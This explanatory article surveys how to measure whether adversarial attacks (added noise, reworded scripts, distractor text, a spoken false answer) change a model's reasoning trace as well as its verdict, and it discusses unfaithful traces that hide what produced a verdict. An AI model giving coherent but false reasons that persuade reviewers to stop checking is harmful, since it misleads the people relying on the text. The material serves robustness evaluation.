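# Measuring whether adversarial attacks change a model's stated reasoning, not only its answer

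## What a count of changed answers misses

Many language models state their reasons before or after giving an answer. This text is the model's *reasoning trace*, also called stated reasoning or chain of thought, and the final answer or label is the *verdict*. To test how easily such a model can be fooled, researchers usually alter its input and count how often the verdict goes wrong. This count doesn't measure changes in the reasoning. An alteration can wreck the reasoning without changing the verdict, or flip the verdict without changing the reasoning, and the two cases have different implications for someone who reads both. Measuring the effect on the reasoning requires a separate comparison and separate scores.

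An employee might receive a ten-second voice message in which a company director seems to ask for an urgent payment, but the voice was generated by software. The employee gives the clip to an *audio-language model*, a language model that takes sound as input and answers in text, and asks whether the voice is real. The model writes that the pitch hardly changes from phrase to phrase and that the speaker never takes a breath, then labels the clip "fake". *SARA* (Nguyen, Fleming and Le, 2026) studied five such models, which comment on six features of a clip before labelling it: tone and pitch, hesitations such as "um", speed, speaking style, signs of life such as breathing, and recording quality.

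Suppose the sender stretches the voice slightly, adds street noise behind it, or has the software speak a reworded script. The voice is still synthetic, so the right answer is still "fake". An *adversarial attack* is a change like this, made to cause an error without changing the right answer. The model's output on the original clip is the *clean run* and its output on the altered clip is the *attacked run*. The standard score is the *attack success rate*, the share of initially correct verdicts that the attack turns wrong. If a model labels 90 of 100 clips correctly and the attack turns 45 of those 90 wrong, the rate is 50%. The calculation uses neither the ten clips that the model got wrong from the start nor the text of the traces.

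### Four outcomes and a separate question

Suppose the model correctly answers "fake" in the clean run and cites flat pitch and missing breaths as its reasons. An attack can then have four outcomes.

| Verdict | Reasoning | What the attacked run might contain | Counts as a success for the attack? | Do the reasons support the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | "Fake"; flat pitch, no breaths | No | Yes |
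| Kept | Changed | "Fake"; a metallic echo | No | Yes |
| | | "Fake"; lively pitch, natural breathing | No | No |
| Changed | Kept | "Real"; flat pitch, no breaths | Yes | No |
| Changed | Changed | "Real"; lively pitch, natural breathing | Yes | Yes |
| | | "Real"; a metallic echo | Yes | No |

The last column does not follow from the first two. Whether the reasoning changed is a matter of comparing the attacked run with the clean run. Whether the reasoning supports the verdict is a matter of comparing two parts of the same run, and an attack that changes both parts can leave them in perfect agreement or in open conflict. (Models also word their reasons differently each time they run on the same clip, so "changed" has to mean changed by more than an ordinary rerun would produce.)

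In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report an attack that changed a model's reasoning but not its answer. They inserted stray fragments of text into a question about three children with 9, 5 and 2 balloons. The model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, still answered 16, but the reasoning it wrote after the answer counted one of the fragments as a fourth child with two balloons and reached 18. A test that counts only changed answers would record this as a failed attack.

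### Two attacks with the same success rate

An invented example shows how much the attack success rate can leave out. In the clean run, a model labels all 100 synthetic audio clips "fake" and gives reasons that support the label. One attacker then adds noise to the clips, and another rewords the script. Each attack changes 50 labels to "real". In both cases, the reasons given for the other 50 clips still support "fake".

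| | Noise | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 50 | 50 |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong verdicts whose reasons point to "fake" | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong verdicts whose reasons point to "real" | 10 | 45 |
| Dissonance | 80% | 10% |
| Coherence | 60% | 95% |

*Dissonance* here is the share of wrong verdicts whose reasons contradict the verdict. *Coherence* is the share of all verdicts whose reasons agree with them. Under the noise attack, the model mostly calls a clip real while listing signs that it is fake. Under the rewording attack, it gives reasons that support its wrong verdict. The rewording attack therefore leaves coherence much higher, but it is more harmful, at least for anyone who relies on the text to catch errors.

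How useful the contradictions are depends on how often the model also contradicts itself on genuine recordings, which the table leaves out. Suppose the test also included 1,000 genuine clips, all correctly labelled "real", and the model's reasons clashed with the label in 50 of them (5%). A reviewer who checked every "real" verdict with clashing reasons would listen to 90 clips under the noise attack, 40 of them synthetic. Under the rewording attack, the reviewer would listen to 55 clips to find only 5 synthetic ones.

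The invented figures are tidier than real results, but Nguyen and colleagues found a similar contrast. On average, acoustic attacks such as added noise reduced coherence much more than changes to the spoken words did, although the word changes fooled the models more often. Results varied widely between models.

Coherence is easy to confuse with correctness and faithfulness. A trace is coherent with its verdict when the reasons support that verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. The reasoning is correct when its statements about the input are true and its steps follow from one another. The trace is faithful when it reflects what actually produced the verdict. A trace can be coherent and correct but unfaithful. For example, it might call a voice synthetic because the pitch is flat. The pitch is flat, and flat pitch does suggest a synthetic voice, but the verdict came from a compression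 artefact that the trace never mentions. Readers can't detect this from the trace alone, so researchers have to alter the input or the trace and observe the effect on the verdict.

### Earlier work on manipulated explanations

Attacks designed to change a model's explanation but not its prediction began with image classifiers, where the explanation is usually a heat map of how much each pixel mattered to the classification. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered images in ways that people could not see. The networks assigned the same labels as before, but the heat maps were very different.

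Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and picked the new heat map in advance. They could give a photograph of a dog the heat map of a cat. Their method searches for an altered image *x′* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖*h*(*x′*) − *h*ₜ‖² + *γ*‖*g*(*x′*) − *g*(*x*)‖²

Here *x* is the original image, *h* is the heat map, *h*ₜ is the map the attacker wants, *g* is the network's output, and *γ* sets the balance between the two terms. The first term moves the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps the prediction close to the original. They ran this attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was around a thousandth.

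The "geometry" in their title explains why this works. All the images that receive the same output form a surface in the space of possible images, and the simplest kind of heat map, the gradient, points at right angles to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot, so the explanation changes while the output stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that this change in direction cannot exceed the greatest curvature multiplied by the distance travelled along the surface, and showed that smoothing the network's response when computing the map makes the manipulation much harder.

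*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) altered the network instead of the images. The researchers retrained image classifiers so that the heat maps highlighted useless or wrong regions, which lowered the accuracy of the network's first guess by about 2%. This is not an adversarial attack in the sense used above, since the input never changes. But it exposes the same gap, because a test of accuracy would hardly detect the manipulation.

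Both results concern heat maps, which a separate procedure computes from the network. A reasoning trace is text that the model itself writes, so a weakness in heat maps does not prove a weakness in traces. However, Jiang and colleagues, who cite both papers as forerunners, use the same attack design on traces. They also optimise an objective with two terms, one that pushes the written reasoning away from the original and one that keeps the answer the same.

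Soon afterwards, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) tested written explanations in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*. Their original model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and explains whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained a second model to take an explanation and generate a hypothesis that might elicit it. Then they took an explanation that the original model had written, turned it into its opposite (by deleting a "not", for instance), and used the second model to generate a hypothesis from it. They gave that hypothesis to the original model to see whether it would write the opposite explanation. Given a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the original model wrote for one hypothesis that snowboarding is done outside, and for a slightly different hypothesis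 that it is not.

Starting from 9,824 test items, Camburu and colleagues found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. They checked 100 by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which leaves about 443 pairs, a success rate of roughly 4.5%. That is low, but the search was crude and recognised a contradiction only if the wording matched exactly. The new hypotheses also did not have to resemble the originals or share the same right answer, so the 4.5% is not comparable to an attack success rate. Camburu and colleagues also caution that a contradiction does not prove that either explanation is unfaithful. A model might detect the dog in a picture when given one question and fail to detect it when given another, in which case both explanations are faithful and the error is in perception.

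In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) came closer to measuring changes in stated reasoning by scoring the answer and the explanation separately under the same attack. Their models select an extract from the input, called a rationale, and then predict using only that extract. The attack inserts a sentence that leaves the right answer unchanged, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable beer review. They measured the drop in task performance, how well the rationale matched one chosen by people, and how much of the inserted sentence the rationale included.

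Under the strongest attack, the rationale models in many cases lost less than 10% in performance, while models that read the whole input lost 11% to 27%. But training on human-chosen rationales made the drop in accuracy 4 to 10 points larger. Changes in the explanation are easy to check in this set-up, because an extract either contains the inserted sentence or does not. The predictor also sees only the extract, so its answer has to depend on the explanation. In later work with free-text explanations, someone has to interpret the stated reasons, and nothing guarantees that the answer depends on them.

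*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) provides the most direct evidence that robust answers do not bring robust explanations. Its attack searches for combinations of trigger words that make a model select a different extract as its explanation while the prediction stays the same, and it succeeded against existing models of this type. Training models to keep their predictions steady under attack did not make their explanations significantly more stable in tests on film reviews and reading-comprehension questions. These experiments cannot settle whether the same holds for larger models that write their reasons freely. If it does, a low success rate for attacks on a model's answers does not show that its reasoning is robust.

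### Whether it matters when only the verdict counts

For some systems, changes in the stated reasoning don't matter because nobody acts on it. If a telephone network blocks every call labelled "fake" and discards the text, its operators need to know how often an attacker can change the label, which the attack success rate measures. They might do better to switch the reasoning off, because in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, acoustic attacks fooled all five models more often when the models wrote out reasons than when they gave only a verdict.

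The objection fails when a person reads the text before deciding. The employee with the payment request sees "real" and a paragraph of reasons. If the paragraph mentions a flat voice without audible breaths, the employee has reason to call the director back. If it describes natural breathing and a lively tone, the attack has fooled the model and also given the employee a reason to stop checking. Dombrowski and colleagues raise the same worry about a doctor who relies on a heat map for a clinical decision. Scores computed from the traces cannot measure how often reviewers would notice a contradiction between the reasons and the answer.

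Diagnosis is another use that survives the objection, though it covers two different jobs. The first is detecting attacks. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell attacked clips from clean ones using coherence scores, perception scores and the model's confidence in its verdict, without analysing the sound directly. It worked moderately well on data like its training data and poorly on data generated by a different model. This kind of detection needs only a statistical link between attacks and odd reasoning, so the traces do not have to be faithful. The second job is finding out why the model failed, which is what developers want when they use explanations for debugging. This does require faithful traces, because a developer who relies on an unfaithful one will repair the wrong fault.

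### What the rules of evidence require

Forensic work is where people most often say that reasons are necessary. Nguyen and colleagues say that experts need auditable, step-by-step explanations for a detector's output to be admissible under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, or to satisfy the European Union's AI Act. They cite a law firm's article for the Rule 702 claim.

Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the party that calls an expert witness must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. None of these conditions mentions an explanation written by a machine. The official notes do require an explanation, but from the witness, who must show how the conclusion rests on an accepted body of learning or experience. The note on the 2023 amendment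 adds that "Nothing in the amendment imposes any new, specific procedures." For forensic testimony, though, it recommends that the judge receive an estimate of the method's error rate where possible. A count of wrong verdicts, including those made under attack, is closer to such an estimate than a model's stated reasons are, however fluent.

A draft federal rule on AI evidence puts slightly more weight on explanation. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised Rule 707 for AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. The party would ordinarily still have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Under the accompanying note, if nobody can explain the process, the court should usually find that its reliability has not been established. But an expert can instead describe how the machine was trained and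 cite validation studies that show a low error rate. The draft would therefore accept a well-tested detector that gives no reasons for its output.

The draft is also not close to becoming law. The committee decided in May 2026 to consult technical experts before continuing, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

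Nguyen and colleagues cite the EU AI Act as a whole and name no article. A duty of transparency could require less than a step-by-step account of each verdict, so the European half of their claim remains unproven.

A more modest argument for forensic use does hold up, which is that the other side can use a trace once it is part of the record. Furman notes that a machine cannot be cross-examined, but that an opponent might still attack its conclusion by pointing to inconsistencies or specific contradictions. In the invented example, an opponent would find such a contradiction in 40 of the 50 wrong verdicts left by the noise attack, but in only 5 of the 50 left by the rewording attack. In the other 45, the court would see a wrong verdict with a page of reasons supporting it.

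## Setting up a fair comparison between clean and attacked runs

The invented noise and rewording attacks were easy to compare because each clip had a single clean trace and a single attacked one. Because real traces vary between runs, a researcher who puts one clean trace beside one attacked trace can't separate what the attack did from what would have happened anyway. A fair comparison takes five steps:

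1. Choose the attack and its strength.
2. Check that the right answer is still the same.
3. Run every item clean and attacked, with the same prompt and settings.
4. Run the clean input several more times to obtain the *rerun baseline*, which is how much traces differ when the input stays the same.
5. Compare the runs item by item, and only then average the differences.

### Choosing the attack

Different attacks alter different parts of the input, so they need different checks. They also change a faithful reasoning trace in different ways.

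| What the attack alters | Example | What has to stay true | What an accurate trace might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound quality | Street noise behind a synthetic voice | The voice is still synthetic and still audible | A remark about the noise |
| Wording of a spoken script | Synonyms in the text that the software reads aloud | The same software reads both scripts | Comments on the new phrasing |
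| Text of a question | Stray fragments between the sentences | The fragments add no relevant facts | A note that the fragments are irrelevant |
| Caption | A false description under a photograph | The photograph still settles the question | A warning that caption and photograph disagree |
| Speech in the recording | A second voice that calls the clip genuine | The speech under test is the same | A mention of the second voice |
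| Conversation | A user who keeps disputing a correct answer | The user offers no new evidence | A reply to the objection |

Some attacks need a specially made clean version. Rewording a spoken script requires a new recording, which changes the pitch and pauses as well as the words. The clean run should therefore use the original script read by the same synthetic voice, so that the effect of the wording isn't confused with that of the voice. When the attack is a user who keeps objecting, the clean version can be a conversation of the same length in which the user neutrally asks the model to check its answer.

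A strong enough alteration destroys the evidence. If street noise drowns out the speaker's breathing, a trace that stops mentioning breaths is accurate. Testing several strengths shows how strong an alteration must be to have this effect.

Some attacks try many variants of an input and keep one that fools the model. Because the model's answers vary from run to run, some variants will succeed by luck, so researchers need to score the chosen variant on fresh runs.

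### Checking the right answer

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) show in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* how much work this check can take. Their test set, Distract-Bench, consists of questions about pictures to which they added true but irrelevant details. One picture shows the puzzle "2005 − 205 = 1300 + butterfly", where the butterfly stands for 500. The altered version has a red ring around 205 and the note "= 200 + 5". The note is correct and doesn't change the answer, but it might lead a model to reply 205.

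The dataset started with 800 pictures and questions. Experts designed 100 additions by hand, and AI models used these as patterns for the rest. Experts then inspected every generated picture and discarded any in which the addition was false, relevant to the question or otherwise unsuitable. This removed more than a third of the items, leaving 506. Without this inspection, the experiment could easily have counted a reasonable response to a bad edit as a failure of the model.

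*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses edits that do change the right answer. Each of its 687 pairs combines one question with two nearly identical pictures, which might differ, for instance, in the number of tiger faces. A model that gives the same answer to both pictures must be wrong about one of them. An unchanged answer, or a trace that still describes the old picture, is therefore a success in Distract-Bench but a failure in VisualFLIP. To interpret either result, a researcher needs to know whether the edit changes the right answer.

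Clean and attacked runs should also take place in separate conversations, unless the conversation is itself the attack. Zhu and colleagues first showed models the two pictures separately, then one after the other in the same conversation. Qwen3.6-Plus repeated its first answer in 6.8% of eligible pairs under the separate arrangement and 39.2% under the shared one. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed, going from 10.1% to 11.4%. (The two arrangements count eligible pairs slightly differently, so the comparison is approximate.)

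### How much traces vary without an attack

Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, asked the two models 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to the usual default of 1. They also tested reworded versions of the questions. To compare responses, they converted each one into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction. Average similarity was between 0.93 and 0.97, out of a maximum of 1.

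Those figures are higher than they would be on the usual similarity scale, which runs from −1 to 1. Dalla Pria and colleagues rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so their 0.93 corresponds to 0.86 on the usual scale. They also compared whole responses, which include the answer as well as the reasoning.

*Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports much more variation. A DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about the same paper eight times, and the average similarity was 0.664 on the ordinary scale. Responses were steadier for questions about what data a paper used (0.750) than for questions about why its authors made their choices. A reasoning trace mostly answers a "why" question, so its rerun baseline may well be towards the lower end. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and neither figure can replace a baseline measured in the attack experiment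 itself.

A similarity score is also hard to interpret without other reference points. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared the traces eight models wrote under two different instructions when shown documents that contradicted known facts. When a model gave opposite answers to the same question, its traces had an average similarity of 0.784. Traces with the same answer scored 0.817, and traces about unrelated questions scored 0.140. Nearly all the similarity came from the shared topic, so a score of 0.784 doesn't show that the reasoning barely changed. The useful comparison is between 0.784 and 0.817, although 0.817 is not a true rerun baseline because the instructions differed within every pair.

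The models also differed in a way the average doesn't show. For GPT-4o, similarity was 0.132 lower when the answer changed (95% interval 0.077 to 0.188). No other model showed a statistically reliable drop, though some had very few changed answers.

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can keep giving the same answer while its explanations contradict each other. The proposed method therefore measures how stable the reasoning is only among runs that share the most common answer. An attack experiment can apply the same idea. If the attack didn't change the model's answer, the fairest baseline is a set of clean reruns that also gave that answer.

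### Why temperature zero is not enough

Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most likely next word, it may produce different text from one run to the next. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each combination of model, method and task 30 times. For the combinations they tested at several temperatures, scores varied about as much at zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more. They suggest that the way providers group and process requests may contribute to this variation.

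*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports more favourable results for temperature zero, with scores that were steadier than at other settings but still somewhat inconsistent. On one mathematics test, a small model's best and worst scores across 64 runs differed by more than 20 percentage points. Both studies measured scores, not the wording of traces, but their results are reason enough to rerun the clean input whatever the temperature.

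There is no standard number of reruns. Potatmitis and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 9 runs to detect instability large enough to matter for a five-point difference in scores, and chose 30 to be safe. Similarity scores vary differently, so a short pilot is a better guide than either number.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains what reruns can and can't fix. The uncertainty in a test result has two sources:

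total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance comes from the model responding differently to the same item on different runs, and data variance comes from the test using one of many equally good sets of items. With *N* items and *K* independent runs of each, the variance of the average is roughly (data variance + prediction variance ÷ *K*) ÷ *N*. Adding runs shrinks only the prediction part, while adding items shrinks both.

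Pairing also helps by removing the differences in question difficulty that affect both sides of a comparison. Wang gives the example of a coding test with 164 questions, on which two models each score about 50%. With separate averages, one model has to lead by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to about 8 points, and doing this while also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

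Even a paired difference can vary between runs. *Scientific Agents* (2026) compared two prompts on the same 280 questions three times and found differences of 1.8, 0.0 and 0.4 percentage points. A researcher who stopped after the first run would have reported an improvement that the second run didn't show.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher runs a model on each of ten synthetic clips five times clean and five times with added noise. For each clip, the rerun baseline is the average similarity over the ten pairs of clean traces. The attacked figure is the average similarity over all 25 pairs of one clean and one attacked trace.

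| Clip | Clean with clean | Clean with attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Clean traces have a similarity of only 0.75 to each other, so when attacked traces have a similarity of 0.67 to clean ones, only the 0.08 difference may be due to the attack. Without this baseline, the full 0.33 shortfall from a perfect match could be mistaken for a large effect.

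A *bootstrap* estimates how uncertain that 0.08 is. The researcher draws ten clips at random from the table, allowing repeats, and averages their drops. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval, which here runs from about 0.04 to 0.12. Because the interval excludes zero, the traces changed by more than reruns alone would explain. If the researcher drew from the two similarity columns separately, the interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.22 and include zero, because the large differences between clips would no longer cancel out.

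The bootstrap has to resample whole clips, because the 25 clean-and-attacked pairs for one clip share the same ten traces. Treating those pairs as independent would make the interval far too narrow. *Scientific Agents* follows this rule in another of its tests by resampling 60 per-problem averages. Ten clips are also very few for a bootstrap, which tends to give intervals that are too narrow in small samples.

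Another reason to run the attacked input several times is that an attack might make a model repeat one stock explanation every time. If that explanation resembles the typical clean trace, the similarity between clean and attacked traces might not drop. Comparing the attacked traces with each other would reveal the loss of variety.

### When a trace ought to change

A drop in similarity below the baseline shows that the reasoning changed, but not that it got worse. If the attack adds traffic noise and the model's trace mentions traffic, the trace is less similar to the clean run's but still accurate.

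Sun and colleagues checked how often models mentioned the irrelevant additions. GPT-5 did so in 9.1% of its correct outputs and 53.4% of its wrong ones. All ten models mentioned the additions more often when they were wrong, which suggests that the additions often misled them, although difficult pictures could also make both mentions and mistakes more likely. Yet Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct mentioned the addition in 35.0% of its correct outputs and lost only 1.2 points of accuracy. Counting every mention as damage would rank it among the worst affected models. It is better to sort the changed statements by whether they are true of the altered input, though the judge doing the sorting will also make mistakes.

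A harmless edit provides a second baseline, because some models react to any alteration. Zhu and colleagues tested five models with edits that changed the right answer and with edits of similar size in an irrelevant part of the picture. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer in 96% of the first group and 2% of the second, so it was clearly responding to the evidence. GPT-5-mini changed its answer in 81% of the first group but also in 40% of the second, where it had no reason to. The 81% alone would therefore overstate how closely it attended to the picture. Ordinary variation between runs may account for part of the 40%, and reruns on the unedited picture would show how much.

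*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) applied this kind of control to reasoning traces. Models answered questions about videos step by step, and software measured the share of claims in each step that the video supported. GPT-4o's share of supported claims fell by 28.4 percentage points when the researchers hid or removed objects, but by 2.8 points when they altered something irrelevant. For CLIP-ViL, the oldest and smallest model, the two drops were much closer, at 18.3 and 8.1 points.

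Rahman and colleagues treat the larger drop in score as evidence that the reasoning depends on what is in the video. This inference is weaker than the control itself, because a model that ignored the change and kept describing a chair that had been removed would also make more unsupported claims, while a model that noticed the chair was gone could keep its score. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to check whether the reasoning trace describes the original scene or the altered one.

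### Scores computed only on errors

Some scores use only part of the data, and an attack changes which part. The clearest case is dissonance, which covers only wrong verdicts, because a successful attack produces many more of them. When Nguyen and colleagues altered the sound of their clips, Qwen2-Audio's dissonance fell from 46.0% to 29.2%. The model's accuracy on clean clips was 97.1%, so the 46.0% covers only about 3 of every 100 clips. The attacks turned nearly half of the correct verdicts wrong, so the 29.2% covers well over 40 of every 100, almost all of which the model had labelled correctly before the attack.

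In an invented example of how this can mislead, a model labels 100 synthetic clips. A trace counts as contradictory if its reasons weigh against the model's own verdict.

| Clips | Clean verdict | Attacked verdict | Contradictory traces, clean | Contradictory traces, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | Right | Wrong | 0 | 8 |
| 56 | Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

Under attack, the number of contradictory traces rose from 2 to 10, and the results for the four clips that were wrong both times didn't change. Dissonance still fell from 50% (2 of 4) to 23% (10 of 44), which could be misread as the attack making the model more consistent.

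The remedy is to publish the table with its counts and compare the same clips before and after the attack. Dissonance is undefined in the clean runs for the 40 clips in the middle row, because their clean verdicts were right. But every trace has a *stance*, the verdict its reasons support, whatever the model answered. In the clean runs, all 40 traces supported "fake". After the attack, 8 still did and 32 supported "real". The attack therefore reversed the stance in 32 of the 40 clips whose verdicts it made wrong, a change that the fall in dissonance hides.

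VisualFLIP has a similar problem. Its main score, the collapse rate, includes only pairs where the model got at least one picture right, and is the share of those pairs in which it gave the same answer for both pictures. Weak models get few counting questions right, so few of their counting pairs enter the score, and Zhu and colleagues warn that a low rate there doesn't mean counting is easy. They also sort all pairs, including those the collapse rate excludes, into four outcomes (both right, same answer, one right with different answers, both wrong).

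The attack success rate needs the same care, since it counts only verdicts that were right at first. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of labelling any given clip correctly on each run. Of the clips it gets right the first time, it will get about 10% wrong on a clean rerun. If it gets 15% wrong under attack, the attack accounts for about 5 percentage points. Researchers can measure the rerun error rate by selecting the correctly labelled clips from one clean run and counting how many the model gets wrong in a second clean run.

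### Adding a control with the reasoning switched off

A last control repeats the clean and attacked runs with the model giving only a verdict. If the attack causes as many new errors without written reasoning as with it, the reasoning is probably not what makes the model vulnerable. If the attack causes many more new errors with written reasoning, the reasoning may be making the attack more effective.

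A model's results with and without stated reasons should be compared on the same items. In one of the reworded-script tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Audio-Flamingo-3 was right about 81.2% of the original clips when it gave reasons and 35.6% when it didn't. The attack success rates were similar, at 90.0% with reasons and 95.6% without, but they covered very different sets of clips. Restricting both rates to clips that the model originally got right both with and without reasons would make them comparable.

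In part of their analysis, Sun and colleagues compared ordinary image models with versions that had extra training in reasoning, using only items that both had answered correctly on the clean picture. After the distractions were added, the ordinary models stayed correct more often, by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Under blur, noise and similar damage to the same 506 pictures, the gap was close to zero. But the extra training changed more than whether the model writes out its reasons, so this is weaker evidence than switching reasoning on and off within one model would give.

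Jeripity Venkata ran Claude and Gemini models with their internal reasoning turned on and off. Both versions still wrote visible step-by-step explanations because the prompt asked for them, so a true verdict-only control requires changing the prompt as well. Researchers also need to check that the setting works. *Scientific Agents* reports that a provider kept returning reasoning text after the experimenters had requested the minimal setting, so they could not tell what the model would have done without reasoning.

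## Measuring how far the content of the reasoning has moved

Researchers can compare the pairs of reasoning traces from matched clean and attacked runs. *Content similarity* is the degree to which the two traces in a pair make the same statements. Researchers can score it in several ways, which can give opposite results for the same texts. In this invented example, an attack might turn the clean trace into either of the other two.

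| Trace | Text | Stance | Word overlap with clean trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The pitch stays flat and there are no audible breaths. These features are consistent with a generated voice. | Fake | 1.00 |
| Negated | The pitch stays flat and there are no audible breaths. These features are not consistent with a generated voice. | Real | 0.97 |
| Reworded | Intonation is monotone and the speaker never inhales. That points to synthesis. | Fake | 0.07 |

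The overlap figures use *ROUGE-L*, a common measure that runs from 0 to 1. It takes the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with or without gaps, doubles its length and divides by the total number of words in both. The clean and negated traces have 18 and 19 words and share a sequence of 18, which gives 36 ÷ 37. The longest sequence shared by the clean and reworded traces is one word, which gives 2 ÷ 30. The score is high for the trace that reaches the opposite conclusion and close to zero for the one that gives the same reasons. Word overlap can still detect verbatim repetition, such as a stock explanation.

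### Embeddings and the missing "not"

Embedding similarity, which compares vectors as in the bird flu experiment, is much less sensitive to rewording. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The method's main weakness is negation.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives an example in which nine embedding models compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Similarity scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase and from 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation. Eight models scored the negation higher, and the ninth scored the two equally.

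That example is worse than average. Cao also took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and created a negated version of the first sentence in each. The first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in about 23% of the pairs rated most similar and in 52% of those rated roughly similar.

Based on these figures, the clean and negated traces about the voice message would probably score around 0.95, as high as many pairs of clean reruns. The problem may also help explain why traces with opposite answers were almost as similar as traces with the same answer in Jeripity Venkata's experiment.

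There are partial remedies. Cao gives more weight to the parts of the vector that best separate negations from paraphrases, without retraining the model. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that extra training on synthetic examples made an embedding model much better at handling negation while keeping its general performance comparable. But a remedy that works on single sentences may not be enough for a reasoning trace, which can contain dozens of sentences, because one reversed sentence has little influence on the vector for the whole text.

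### Asking a judge to rate similarity

A *judge*, here a second language model, can detect a "not" and recognise a paraphrase. It reads both traces and rates the pair on a written scale. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used this method on Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, which reasoned step by step about a clip before answering a question on it. The judge, Mistral-Small-3.1, compared the trace for the original clip with the trace for an altered one. A rating of 5 meant identical meaning, and 1 meant that the traces contradicted each other and reached opposing conclusions.

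The questions came from three test sets. SAKURA has 500 multiple-choice questions on each of four topics (animal sounds, language, speaker gender and speaker emotion). MMAR has 1,000 questions about mixtures of speech, music and other sounds from real videos, and MMAU has 1,000 clips with expert-level questions.

Mousavi and colleagues altered the clips in three ways:

- They added white noise at five levels. At the faintest, 20 decibels, the original sound has 100 times the power of the noise. At the loudest, −20 decibels, the noise has 100 times the power of the sound.
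- They silenced between 20% and 100% of the clip, in chunks spread over its length.
- On SAKURA, they added a synthetic voice that repeated either a wrong or a correct answer, no louder than roughly the original sound.

The table gives the average similarity ratings for animal sounds and for MMAU.

| Change to the audio | Audio Flamingo 3, animals | Qwen2.5-Omni, animals | Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAU |
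|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 4.41 | 4.58 | 4.44 | 4.33 |
| 20% silenced | 4.60 | 4.68 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| Loudest noise | 2.89 | 2.45 | 3.57 | 3.22 |
| Fully silenced | 3.01 | 2.35 | 3.65 | 3.39 |
| Correct answer spoken | 4.25 | 4.46 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wrong answer spoken | 3.04 | 3.56 | Not tested | Not tested |

Accuracy and similarity both changed little until the noise was as powerful as the original sound, or until more than 60% of the clip was silent, and then fell sharply. Mousavi and colleagues do not report how similar two clean runs are. As a rough substitute, the ratings under faint noise suggest that a barely disturbed trace scores about 4.4 on these questions, not 5.

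The spoken wrong answer damaged the verdicts most visibly. On animal sounds, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell from about 75% to about 25%. Qwen2.5-Omni held up slightly better but also lost a lot of accuracy. A likely reason is that both models rely heavily on speech, as they did in a separate test with questions that required both speech and background sound.

Audio Flamingo 3's similarity rating on animal sounds was almost the same for a spoken wrong answer (3.04) as for complete silence (3.01). The rating alone therefore doesn't show whether the model heard false information or nothing at all.

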